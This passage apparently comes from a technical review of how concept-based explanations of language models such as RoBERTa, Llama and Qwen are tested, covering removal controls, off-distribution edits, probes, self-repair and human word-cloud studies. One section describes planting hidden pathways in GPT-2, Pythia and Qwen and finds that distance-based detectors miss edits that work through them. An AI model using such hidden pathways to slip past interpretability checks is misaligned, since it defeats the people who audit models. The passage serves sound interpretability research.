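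E[(*x*·*u*)²] = ‖*x*‖² / *d*

Removing a random direction from a 768-dimensional vector reduces its squared length by an average of 1/768, or 0.13%. In the example, removing the concept vector reduces it by 16.2 out of 17, or 95%, which is more than 700 times as much. The control is even weaker in larger models. Llama-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so removing a random direction reduces their squared length by only about 0.024%.

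Removing a real concept vector takes away a share cos²*θ* of the sentence representation, where *θ* is the angle between the two. In the example, that angle is only 12.5 degrees. Small angles are plausible in real models. Yu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that vectors in the upper layers crowd into a narrow range of directions (anisotropy), which puts different concepts close together. An average of such vectors may point in nearly the same direction as many sentence representations. Removing it would then take away a large part of each representation, whatever the concept means.

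Removing a random direction noticeably lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa's probes on film reviews and AG News, the same two settings where removing the salient concept pushed accuracy below chance. If the random directions were evenly spread, these two probes must be unusually sensitive to small changes, perhaps because many representations lie close to the boundary between labels. A large drop in these settings is therefore weaker evidence that the concept matters than an equally large drop elsewhere.

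### Better-matched controls

LACOAT's random vectors are as long as the concept vector, so subtracting either one moves the representation the same distance. Subtracting the random vectors flipped almost no labels, which shows that not every move of that distance disrupts the classifier.

The two edits still differ in direction. Subtracting (4, 2) from (4, 1) leaves (0, −1), which is much shorter than the original vector and on the other side of the boundary. In 768 dimensions, a random vector of equal length is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the few that the classifier responds to. Subtracting it usually makes the representation longer and barely changes the score. The control shows that the concept vector affects the prediction more than an arbitrary vector does, but not that this concept matters more than others the model has learned.

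Garg and colleagues address this with their control that uses other codebook vectors. For each sentence, they remove five vectors used elsewhere in the data, one at a time, and average the resulting accuracies. They report this control for three of their four models, leaving out Llama.

| Model and dataset | Original accuracy | Salient concept removed | Other codebook vectors removed | Random direction removed |
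|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91.2% | 61.3% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| BERT, toxic comments | 90.0% | 73.7% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| BERT, AG News | 74.6% | 64.9% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, film reviews | 87.3% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
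| Qwen, toxic comments | 83.1% | 58.1% | 65.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen, AG News | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 88.8% |

The salient concept had a larger effect than the other codebook vectors in eight of the nine settings. This is the paper's best evidence that the drops are specific to the chosen concept. It is strongest for BERT and for RoBERTa on toxic comments, where the other vectors caused at most about a quarter of the drop that the salient concept did.

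Elsewhere, much of the effect is not specific to the salient concept. For RoBERTa on AG News, removing vectors assigned to other tokens caused a drop 70% as large as removing the salient concept did. For Qwen, the figure was 64% on film reviews and 72% on toxic comments, and on AG News removing the other vectors caused a larger drop than removing the salient concept. Removing a random direction had almost no effect on Qwen in any of these settings, so using only that control would have made the concepts look far more specific than they are.

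Garg and colleagues also choose the other vectors in a way that favours the salient concept. They draw them with a probability proportional to their distance from the salient concept's vector, which makes them less likely to pick nearby vectors that might have had nearly the same effect. Distant vectors are also more likely to belong to the other class, and when they do, the comparison partly tests whether a vector leans towards the right class. Drawing only vectors with a similar mix of classes would be a stricter test. If "boring" and "overlong" lowered accuracy as much as "fake" and "parody" did in the Bridges review, the result would be evidence about negativity in general rather than imitation.

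None of the three controls makes sure that projection removes the same amount as the concept does. A size-matched control would use a random direction at the same angle *θ* to the sentence representation:

*r* = cos *θ* · *x*/‖*x*‖ + sin *θ* · *w*

Here *w* is a random unit vector perpendicular to *x*. Projecting out *r* removes a fraction cos²*θ* of the squared length of *x*, the same fraction as projecting out the concept vector. This leaves a shrunken copy of *x* plus a random component.

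In the example, this would leave *x* at 4.7% of its original size, or about (0.19, 0.05), plus a random part of length 0.87. The random part is spread over 768 dimensions, so it would usually be too small to change the sign of the second number, and the label would stay the same in more than nine cases out of ten. Real classifiers also add a fixed offset to their scores, and with so little of *x* left, the offset could decide the label for nearly every review. Accuracy would then fall towards 50%. If the size-matched control also caused a large drop, losing so much of the vector could explain much of the concept's effect. If accuracy stayed high, or stopped near 50% while removing the concept pushed it to 6%, the difference would have to come from the concept's direction.

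### Activations the model never produces

Even with a matched control, the classifier may not process the altered vector normally. If the first number is close to 4 in every real review, then (0.4, −0.8) is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike any activation the model produces on ordinary inputs. The classifier was not trained on such vectors, so its response may reveal little about how it handles reviews. Garg and colleagues trained their probe, a two-layer network, only on unaltered representations and applied it to the altered ones without retraining.

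Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily editing activations leads to this problem. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of a point at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a point at its top gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc even though both original points are ordinary activations. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

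They also measured the problem in real networks for three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and patching along directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS). All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. They did not test projecting out discovered concepts, but that can cause the same problem. If every natural activation contains a substantial amount of a concept vector, an activation with none of it is unusual.

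An unusual activation isn't necessarily a problem. Suppose an edit adds a vector *v* to the activation *h*, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix *W*. If *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so the edit doesn't change the layer's output. Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless for claims about the layer's overall computation.

They call a change pernicious when it activates a route that the network doesn't normally use. In their example, a small network with three hidden units assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, inputs from class B activate none, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers then add the average difference between the classes to a class B activation, which should make it look like class A. The prediction changes to A, but only because the third unit turns on, while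 the two units that normally respond to class A inputs stay off. When the researchers move the edited activation to the nearest point within the range of real class A activations, the third unit turns off and the prediction no longer changes to A.

An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network adds a context signal. For some values of this signal, the same edit gives the expected label, but for others it gives a completely different label that the network would not have produced without the edit. A test on a single dataset could easily miss this.

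Whether an unusual activation matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control a model's output may not mind if an edit works through an unnatural route, but such a route would be a serious problem for the claim that RoBERTa normally uses an imitation concept to judge reviews. Grant and colleagues offer no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. They recommend reporting how far edited activations depart from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts. They also show that training DAS to keep its edits close to natural activations can reduce this gap without making the edits less successful, though a hidden route could still remain.

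Researchers had already disagreed about a similar problem in activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov and colleagues, constructs a misleading direction by adding two others. Activations along the first differ between the two inputs but cannot affect the output, while activations along the second could affect the output but are the same for both inputs. Patching along the combined direction picks up the difference in the first and so changes the activation along the second. This changes the output as if the patch had replaced information that the model was using.

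Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the proposed test for it would also reject good explanations. Their example is a toy network from Makelov et al. that copies its input to its output through one of three hidden units. Patching that unit to change the input from 1 to 5 correctly produces 5. The test keeps only the part of the patched direction that can change the output through the output weights. Patching along that part produces 1.8, a rise of 0.8 instead of 4, so the test would class 80% of a genuine effect as illusory.

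Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. In one experiment, the suspect patches produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, on a task that GPT-2 normally gets right 91.6% of the time. They accept that the geometry Makelov and colleagues describe will be common, but see it as a fact about how networks represent information.

### Planting a hidden pathway

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which edits work through the normal mechanism, so it is hard to settle how often the problem occurs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two sizes of the open model Pythia, and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

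ReLU(*u*·*x* − *b*)

where *x* is the activation at some later layer, *u* is a chosen direction, and *b* is slightly higher than *u*·*x* ever gets on the test prompts. The unit stays silent on all of those prompts, so the model's answers don't change. An edit that pushes the activation far enough along *u* switches it on.

Liu and Chen then made edits intended to change the model's answer, for example from "is" to "are" or from "he" to "she". They tested about 1.4 million edits, running each one with the planted pathways on and again with them off. If an edit gave the intended answer only when the pathways were on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

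Measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones did not detect such cases in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 50% is chance. On the pronoun task, two distance measures from earlier work scored between 21% and 46%, so the wrong-mechanism edits tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. Showing that the edited vectors in a concept-removal test are close to real ones therefore doesn't rule out this problem.

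Their alternative records the range of activity of each unit later in the network during natural runs that give the same answer, then repeats the edited run with each of these units held within its range. If the decision depended on abnormal activity, much of the edit's effect disappears. This detector scored between 82% and 100% when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, with scores of 39% to 70% on the three larger models.

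Searching for edits with a large effect made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed units outside their normal ranges, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. DAS is trained only to produce the intended answer, and the planted pathways were easier to exploit than the model's own. On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that came mainly from planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

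The problem seems much rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and Pythia relied on units outside their normal ranges, and none did in Qwen with standard methods. But when they barred DAS from using the most important directions in Qwen's activations, about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task showed signs of depending on abnormal activity. They could not confirm the mechanism because Qwen had no planted pathway.

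When tested on the models with planted pathways, this check caught between 80% and 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that involved units outside their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that involve out-of-range units, but almost no evidence about those that involve only unusual combinations. These rates also come from edits designed to swap one answer for another. The rate for deleting a concept from a review classifier could be higher or lower.

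### Training concepts to have a large effect

HI-Concept (High-Impact Concepts) searches for concepts based partly on whether they have a large effect on the model's prediction. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* that methods without this goal tend to find patterns that only correlate with the prediction.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often appears with "mess", a concept-discovery method might explain the negative prediction with a concept about weather. Removing the weather concept would not change the prediction, so a user who relied on this explanation would be wrong about how the model behaves. Zhao and colleagues compare this to ice cream sales and sunburn, which rise together in hot weather although neither causes the other. They want explanations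 that let people correctly predict what would happen if a feature changed.

HI-Concept expresses an activation as the strengths *p* of a small number of concepts, usually ten. A small network *g* rebuilds the activation from these strengths, and the rest of the original model, *ψ*, turns the rebuilt activation into a prediction. Training rewards rebuilt activations that are close to the originals and lead to the same predictions. It also encourages concepts to differ from one another and to match real examples. The new part is a causality loss:

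*L* = −Σ |*ψ*(*g*(*p* with concept *i* set to zero)) − *ψ*(*g*(*p*))|

The sum is over training examples and a selection of concepts. Training minimizes *L*, which maximizes the change in the prediction because of the minus sign.

Zhao and colleagues evaluate the concepts with two impact scores. CACE adds up the changes in the model's output probabilities when a concept is removed, then averages over concepts. The other score uses recovery, which is the share of the original model's predictions that the rebuilt activations reproduce. It is the average change in recovery when one concept is removed. The table compares HI-Concept with ConceptSHAP, an earlier method with a similar design but no causality loss, and with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise data with a few directions. Each cell shows recovery with all concepts present, followed by the average change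 in recovery in percentage points. IMDB is a set of film reviews.

| Model and dataset | ConceptSHAP | PCA | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 95.8%; 0.06 | 96.7%; 0.02 | 93.0%; 8.99 |
| BERT, AG News | 93.5%; 4.44 | 99.8%; 0.01 | 99.9%; 10.54 |
| Llama, IMDB | 18.8%; 1.60 | 95.2%; 0.03 | 87.9%; 28.69 |
| Llama, AG News | 17.0%; 2.83 | 85.4%; 0.03 | 81.5%; 27.79 |

HI-Concept had the largest change in recovery in all six combinations of model and dataset in the paper's main comparison, and the highest CACE in five. The paper's headline result is the improvement over ConceptSHAP from 2.83 to 27.79 points for Llama on AG News. ConceptSHAP is a poor baseline there because it reproduced only 17% of Llama's predictions, so there was little left to disrupt by removing a concept. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), an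 earlier version of the paper, includes an even clearer case, in which ConceptSHAP reproduced none of the language model T5's predictions on AG News and therefore scored exactly zero on the change in recovery. PCA is a fairer comparison for Llama because its recovery was slightly higher than HI-Concept's. Removing any one of PCA's directions still changed almost nothing.

The causality loss rewards nearly the same quantity that CACE measures, which gives HI-Concept an advantage over methods with other goals. A high score on new examples shows that the training worked and that its effect generalises beyond the training data, but it can't independently confirm that the original model relies on these concepts. The network that rebuilds the activations is also trained, so it can learn to make the rebuilt activation depend heavily on a single concept, even if the original activation represents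 the same information in several places.

Zhao and colleagues also have evidence beyond these scores. In a synthetic image task with known concepts, they varied the correlation between concepts. HI-Concept's lead over ConceptSHAP in the change in recovery grew from 3.3 points at the lowest correlation to 6.2 at the highest. This fits their argument that an impact objective helps most when misleading correlations are common. They also added concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and expected recovery to rise gradually if each concept contributed. For T5 on AG News, however, recovery stayed at zero for the first five concepts, then jumped to 50% with the sixth and 99% with the seventh. The paper also reports a study in which HI-Concept's explanations helped people guess a model's predictions.

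Liu and Chen's DAS experiments show the risk of rewarding a large effect by itself, since the search can find routes that the model doesn't normally use. HI-Concept's other training goals provide some protection, which Zhao and colleagues tested for BERT on AG News by leaving out one goal at a time. Without the causality loss, recovery stayed at 99.9%, but the average change from removing a concept fell from 10.54 points to 2.95. Without the goal of reproducing BERT's predictions, the average change rose to 17.41 points, the largest of any version, but recovery fell to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that that version's results "cannot be trusted".

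## Does the test examine the model itself, and what does a small drop mean?

The probe whose accuracy fell to 5.9% is not part of RoBERTa, which makes its own prediction from layer 12. The drop shows that the probe relied on the removed direction, but RoBERTa's later layers may rely on something else.

### A probe in place of the later layers

Garg and colleagues split the sentences into 20 groups with the same mix of labels and test each group with a probe trained on the others. They keep the version of the probe that does best on unaltered vectors. The vectors come from layer 8 of 12 in BERT and RoBERTa, layer 28 of 32 in Llama, and layer 32 of 36 in Qwen.

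The LACOAT test by Yu and colleagues needs no probe, so a flipped label there is a change in the model's own output.

A probe is trained on the correct labels rather than the model's predictions, so it can disagree with the model. On the Bridges review, it might predict "positive" where RoBERTa predicts "negative". Before any removal, the probe classified 87.8% of film reviews correctly, compared with 96.3% for the RoBERTa classifier in the LACOAT test. The two papers used separately fine-tuned classifiers, but if these were equally accurate, the probe and the model would disagree on at least 8.5% of reviews.

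The probe also receives less information than the model's next layer does, because its only input is the altered [CLS] vector. Layers 9 to 12 keep updating the [CLS] vector using the vectors of all the tokens. If researchers delete an imitation pattern from the [CLS] vector at layer 8, layer 9 can recover it from the vector for the word "imitation", which they left unchanged.

The test examines Llama and Qwen even less directly. These models predict from the last token's vector, and no later layer takes the averaged sentence representation as input. Removing a concept from that average therefore cannot change what either model predicts, even if it changes the probe's output.

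In one case, removal raised a probe's accuracy, from 53.7% to 70.7% on film reviews at layer 4 of RoBERTa. Garg and colleagues suggest that the removed features were noisy or redundant. The edit may instead have added information, because the choice of vector to remove depends on the model's final prediction.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

High probe accuracy shows that an activation contains some information, but the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties by removing them from its last-layer vectors and then using BERT's own final step to predict words from the altered vectors.

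Elazar and colleagues removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

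| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

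Probes detected phrase boundaries in BERT far more accurately than the 59% that guessing would achieve, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after Elazar and colleagues removed information about those boundaries. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance to word prediction. The slight improvement occurred when BERT could see the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

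A drop after removal can also be misleading. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a classifier that predicts profession and ignores gender. If gender and profession are correlated in the training data, a probe for gender tends to give some weight to profession, even when gender information alone would be enough.

In an invented example, the first number in a vector stands for profession and the second for gender. The correct gender direction is (0, 1), but the probe finds (1, 2). Projecting that direction out of (1, 3) leaves (−0.4, 0.2). The profession number has changed sign, so the classifier's answer changes, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

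Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem by testing RoBERTa classifiers that they had trained not to use a particular concept. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeatedly removing the concept reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever the concept was correlated with the label in the data used to remove it.

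More precise removal helps. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) examined three cases. In two of them, INLP, the removal method from *Amnesic Probing*, failed its own control because removing random directions did more damage. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, which calculate what to remove from averages and correlations in the data instead of training a series of probes. But a codebook vector or cluster average can have the same fault as a slanted probe, since it includes whatever else its tokens have in common.

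Newer studies have found that information can be present without being used in models whose workings are easier to check. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes can read the nesting depth, a distance, and the most recent unclosed bracket from the activations. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affects performance, but blocking attention to the unclosed bracket makes performance collapse.

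Low probe accuracy also doesn't prove that a vector has no effect on a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines an image model that counts objects. In the model's middle layers, the vectors for the objects affect the answer, even though a probe can barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe can read the count from those vectors, but they no longer affect the answer.

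Inspecting the probe's weights doesn't solve the problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a probe for true and false statements into SAE features. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Features chosen partly by their activity flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as features chosen by direction alone.

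### Altering the model and letting it run

A better test of the Bridges review would run RoBERTa up to layer 8, remove the imitation direction, and then run layers 9 to 12 and the classification head on the result. If "negative" became less likely, the model's own prediction would have depended on that direction.

The result would also depend on where the researchers remove the direction. Editing only the [CLS] vector tests whether the model needs the information already gathered there, while editing every token's vector tests whether it needs the direction anywhere in that layer. For Llama, researchers would have to edit the token vectors rather than their average, then let the remaining layers produce the answer.

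Elazar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on BERT. They used INLP to remove information about broad part of speech from the word vectors at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes to check whether the information had returned. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the later layers largely recovered it, and probe accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Removing it from a later layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read, so BERT could rebuild the property from the information left in the vectors and from the surrounding words.

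A probe attached to the edited layer would miss this recovery and could make the concept look more necessary than it is. LACOAT's test avoids this problem by editing the last layer, which is followed only by the classification head. The test therefore shows which directions the head responds to, but little about how earlier layers produced the last layer's representation.

### Surrogates that do the explanation's work

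Some evaluations replace part of the model with a surrogate that computes the output from the concepts. If the surrogate's predictions match the model's, researchers count the explanation as faithful. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, show that a good match can come from the surrogate rather than the concepts.

They tested surrogates on an image classifier with three explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the weights of the classifier's last layer, so it described that layer exactly. The second kept the same concept directions but assigned the concepts random importance. The worst used random directions and random importance scores. The table shows how often each surrogate chose the same top class as the model.

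| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | ICE's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct directions, random importance | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random directions and importance | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate gave the random explanation by far the best score. It trains a two-layer network with about a million parameters to turn concept strengths back into activations. Random directions can preserve a lot of information about an activation, and such a network can learn to use it. The surrogate for ICE, another method of finding concepts in images, has no trained network, but it does not use the importance scores, so its score could not show that they were random.

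SURF is Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, and it allows only a weighted sum:

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ *α*ᵢₖ *p*ᵢₖ

Here *ŷ*ᵢ is the score for class *i*, *p*ᵢₖ is the strength of that class's concept *k* in the activation, and *α*ᵢₖ is the concept's stated importance. Nothing in the formula is trained. Even so, agreement on the top class was 97.5% with random importance scores. The error over all class probabilities was 0.862 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the top class can match even when the probabilities differ greatly.

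HI-Concept has a similar weakness, because the trained network with which Zhao and colleagues rebuild activations is not part of the original model.

Kumar and Ahuja also consider removal tests unreliable, partly because altered activations may be off-distribution, but did not include these tests in this comparison. Their results show that trained surrogates can fail badly, but do not show how removal tests would have scored. SURF covers only the last layer, where a weighted sum matches what the model does. It would be a poor surrogate for layers 9 to 12 of RoBERTa.

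### Why removing SAE features did almost nothing

A misleading test can also miss a concept that matters. Garg and colleagues found that removing the ten most active SAE features hardly affected the probes for Llama and Qwen. The table compares relative drops in accuracy, and a negative number means accuracy rose slightly.

| Dataset | Llama, CLVQ-VAE | Llama, SAE | Qwen, CLVQ-VAE | Qwen, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
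| Film reviews | 13.3% | 0.3% | 30.0% | 0.7% |
| Toxic comments | 5.9% | 0.3% | 30.1% | 0.2% |
| AG News | 1.6% | −0.1% | 15.1% | −0.2% |

These numbers are for the cross-layer SAE, which predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier one's. A single-layer SAE did about as badly. But SAEs often had large effects on BERT and RoBERTa. On AG News, removing single-layer SAE features lowered BERT's accuracy by 64.4%, compared with 13.0% for CLVQ-VAE features.

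Garg and colleagues explain the small drop by suggesting that an SAE splits one concept over many features, so removing a few leaves the rest in place. If so, removing more features should have a larger effect. On film reviews, Llama's accuracy was 90.8% after one feature was removed and 90.9% after five or ten. Qwen's fell only from 88.3% with one feature removed to 87.3% with ten. The SAE for Llama has 65,536 features, so a concept could still be split over hundreds of them, but these results do not show that it is. In their appendix, Garg and colleagues interpret the flat results as a sign that the number of directions is not the problem.

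The edits may have removed very little of the sentence representation. A codebook vector is an average of activations, so it contains whatever nearly all activations share. The SAE subtracts an adjustable offset, which starts at the average activation, before detecting features, so its directions are less likely to contain that shared part. Reporting the fraction of each vector's length that the projection removed would show how much this matters.

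The choice of direction could also weaken the edit. Garg and colleagues remove the encoder directions that detect features, not the decoder directions that rebuild the activation. Suppose the feature for "superb" has the decoder direction (1, 0) and the feature for "excellent" has (0.6, 0.8). The encoder can detect "superb" without reacting to "excellent" by using (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero.

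An activation of (5, 0) contains only "superb". Projecting out the decoder direction leaves (0, 0). Projecting out the encoder direction leaves (1.8, 2.4), which is exactly three times the direction for "excellent". After this second edit, the detector for "superb" no longer activates, but a sentiment probe would probably still classify the result as positive.

Encoder directions made sense for the cross-layer SAE because its decoder directions belong to the later layer. The single-layer SAE doesn't have this problem, so researchers could repeat its test with decoder directions. The VQLC paper gives some reason to expect a different result, since two ways of removing the same SAE feature from Qwen had very different effects. But encoder directions worked well on BERT, so they can't be the whole explanation.

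The test requires averaging over tokens only for Llama and Qwen, which may explain part of the difference between models. In a 25-token sentence, a feature active on only one token contributes a twenty-fifth of its strength to the average. Codebook vectors lowered Qwen's accuracy despite the same averaging, perhaps because they contain a part that all the tokens share. Removing the feature from each token's vector before averaging would test this.

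Garg and colleagues also tried another SAE design, which keeps exactly 32 features active for each token. In five of its six results on Llama and Qwen, the change in accuracy ranged from a 1.5% rise to a 1.3% drop, but accuracy for Qwen on toxic comments fell by 16.4%. They think the overall pattern points to a broader limitation of SAEs. The 16.4% drop, which comes from a single training run, suggests that SAE features can sometimes matter to a probe even on averaged vectors.

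### Redundancy and self-repair

Even a test on the complete model can miss a concept that contributes to a prediction. One reason is redundancy. If two directions both carry the information that a review is negative, removing one may change nothing because the other is enough. Another reason is self-repair, in which other parts of the model change their behaviour after the removal and make up for the loss.

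*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a few equations to show how a later component can compensate for one that has been removed. A component *x* receives a signal *u* and passes it on, so *x* = *u*. The output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is a later component that is normally zero. If researchers set *x* to zero, *f* becomes *u*. The output is therefore *u* both before and after the removal, even though *x* had been producing all of it.

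Removal also has no effect if *f* always equals −*x*, because the later component cancels whatever *x* contributes and the output is always zero. Researchers can measure *x*'s direct contribution by holding *f* at its original value while removing *x*. The output then changes in both examples.

Real models show a mixture of such responses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, from the language model Pythia-410M. As it removes the first ten heads that retrieve information, one by one, backup heads contribute more. Other heads, which normally suppress copied answers, almost stop doing so. Some of the apparent repair therefore comes from this loss of suppression.

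Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such brakes explain self-repair and that no special reaction to damage is needed. They describe a unit's response as

*E* = own + *γλ*

where "own" is a constant for that unit, *λ* is the strength of the intervention, and *γ* is a fixed coefficient that is already at work in the undamaged model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed this rule, on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name. All seven worked against the removed signal.

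For example, suppose one component adds 1 to the score for "negative", and a second component always subtracts 60% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component also removes the second's effect, so the score falls by only 0.4. The drop correctly measures the net effect of the removal but understates the first component's direct contribution.

No later layers of Llama or Qwen ran after the edit, so self-repair can't explain the weak SAE results, though redundancy within the vector still could. Testing the complete model removes the doubt about the probe, but later layers can then compensate for the edit, which makes a small effect harder to interpret.

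### What a null result permits

A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. At layer 0 of RoBERTa, the input layer, Garg and colleagues' probes scored about 50% on film reviews and 25% on AG News before any removal. Guessing would give about the same scores, so removal could not be expected to lower them. Garg and colleagues conclude that early layers contain few concepts relevant to the task. But the [CLS] vector at layer 0 is the same for every sentence because it has not yet received information from the other tokens, so a probe on it could not have detected concepts in the words.

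Researchers can check a test's sensitivity by removing something that should matter. For Qwen on film reviews, removing codebook vectors lowered accuracy by 30%. The probe could therefore respond to an edit, so the SAE result there gives some information about the directions removed. For Llama on AG News articles, no method in the comparison lowered accuracy by more than 4.7%, which makes the SAE's near-zero result much less informative.

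They also need to check that the concept is gone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores a removal on completeness, which is how fully it changes the target, and selectivity, which is how well it preserves everything else. Doing nothing at all is perfectly selective, so the paper combines the two scores with a harmonic mean:

*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

If completeness *C* is 0 and selectivity *S* is 1, reliability *R* is 0. Raising completeness to 0.2 with the same selectivity gives a reliability of only 0.33. After removing a discovered concept, researchers could train a new classifier to see whether it can still recover a token's original cluster or codebook vector.

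If a sensitive test removes the concept completely and the full model's output stays the same, researchers can conclude that the model did not need the concept at that layer for those inputs. To claim that the concept contributed nothing, they would also have to remove likely backups along with it and measure its direct contribution while holding later components fixed. The SAE results for Llama and Qwen show only that the probes could classify averaged vectors almost as well without ten particular encoder directions. These results don't show that the SAE features are unimportant to either model, or that CLVQ-VAE's concepts are more faithful.

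## How are human ratings of concept visualisations collected?

Human studies test how people interpret an explanation, whereas perturbation tests alter a concept's vector and measure the effect on a classifier. Researchers have asked people to guess the model's prediction, say whether an explanation helps them, pick the words that caused a prediction, and judge whether a cluster of words is meaningful. Each task tests a different claim, so a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on another.

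### Guessing the prediction from a word cloud

Garg and colleagues' study of CLVQ-VAE had fourteen annotators. For each of 19 sentences from the film-review dataset, the researchers found the salient token, looked up its codebook vector and made a word cloud from the tokens assigned to that vector. For comparison, they also made word clouds from the clusters of the older LACOAT method.

The annotators saw only the clouds, without the sentence, the model's prediction or the true label. For each cloud, they guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative" and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Some clouds made this easy, such as the one for a sentence that praised the acting as "superb", which included "outstanding", "fantastic", "awesome" and "magnificent".

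The main score is the model alignment rate, the share of guesses that match the model's prediction. "Alignment" here does not mean aligning AI with human values.

Alignment = 100% × (1 / (|*A*| · |*I*|)) Σₐ Σᵢ **1**[*g*ₐᵢ = *m*ᵢ]

Here |*A*| is the number of annotators and |*I*| the number of sentences. Annotator *a*'s guess for sentence *i* is *g*ₐᵢ, and the model's prediction is *m*ᵢ. The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Fourteen annotators and 19 sentences give 266 guesses per method, so the published percentages correspond to the counts in the table.

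| Method | Matching guesses | Model alignment rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 208 of 266 | 78.20% | 8.44 |
| Clustering | 144 of 266 | 54.14% | 5.98 |

Random guessing would match about half the predictions, so CLVQ-VAE's clouds clearly helped annotators guess, while the clustering clouds hardly helped. The confidence ratings are harder to interpret because Garg and colleagues report only averages, which don't show whether annotators were more confident when they were right.

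The researchers kept the study small because interpreting word clouds is demanding and tired annotators become less reliable. They also cite as a precedent the LACOAT study, which used 50 sentences and four annotators. Still, the 266 guesses cover only 19 word clouds per method, and adding annotators would not make those 19 sentences more representative.

### Why half the predictions were wrong

The RoBERTa classifier in the LACOAT test labelled 96.3% of film reviews correctly, so on average it would mislabel fewer than one of 19 randomly chosen sentences. A cloud that revealed only a review's true sentiment would therefore seem to reveal the model's prediction too.

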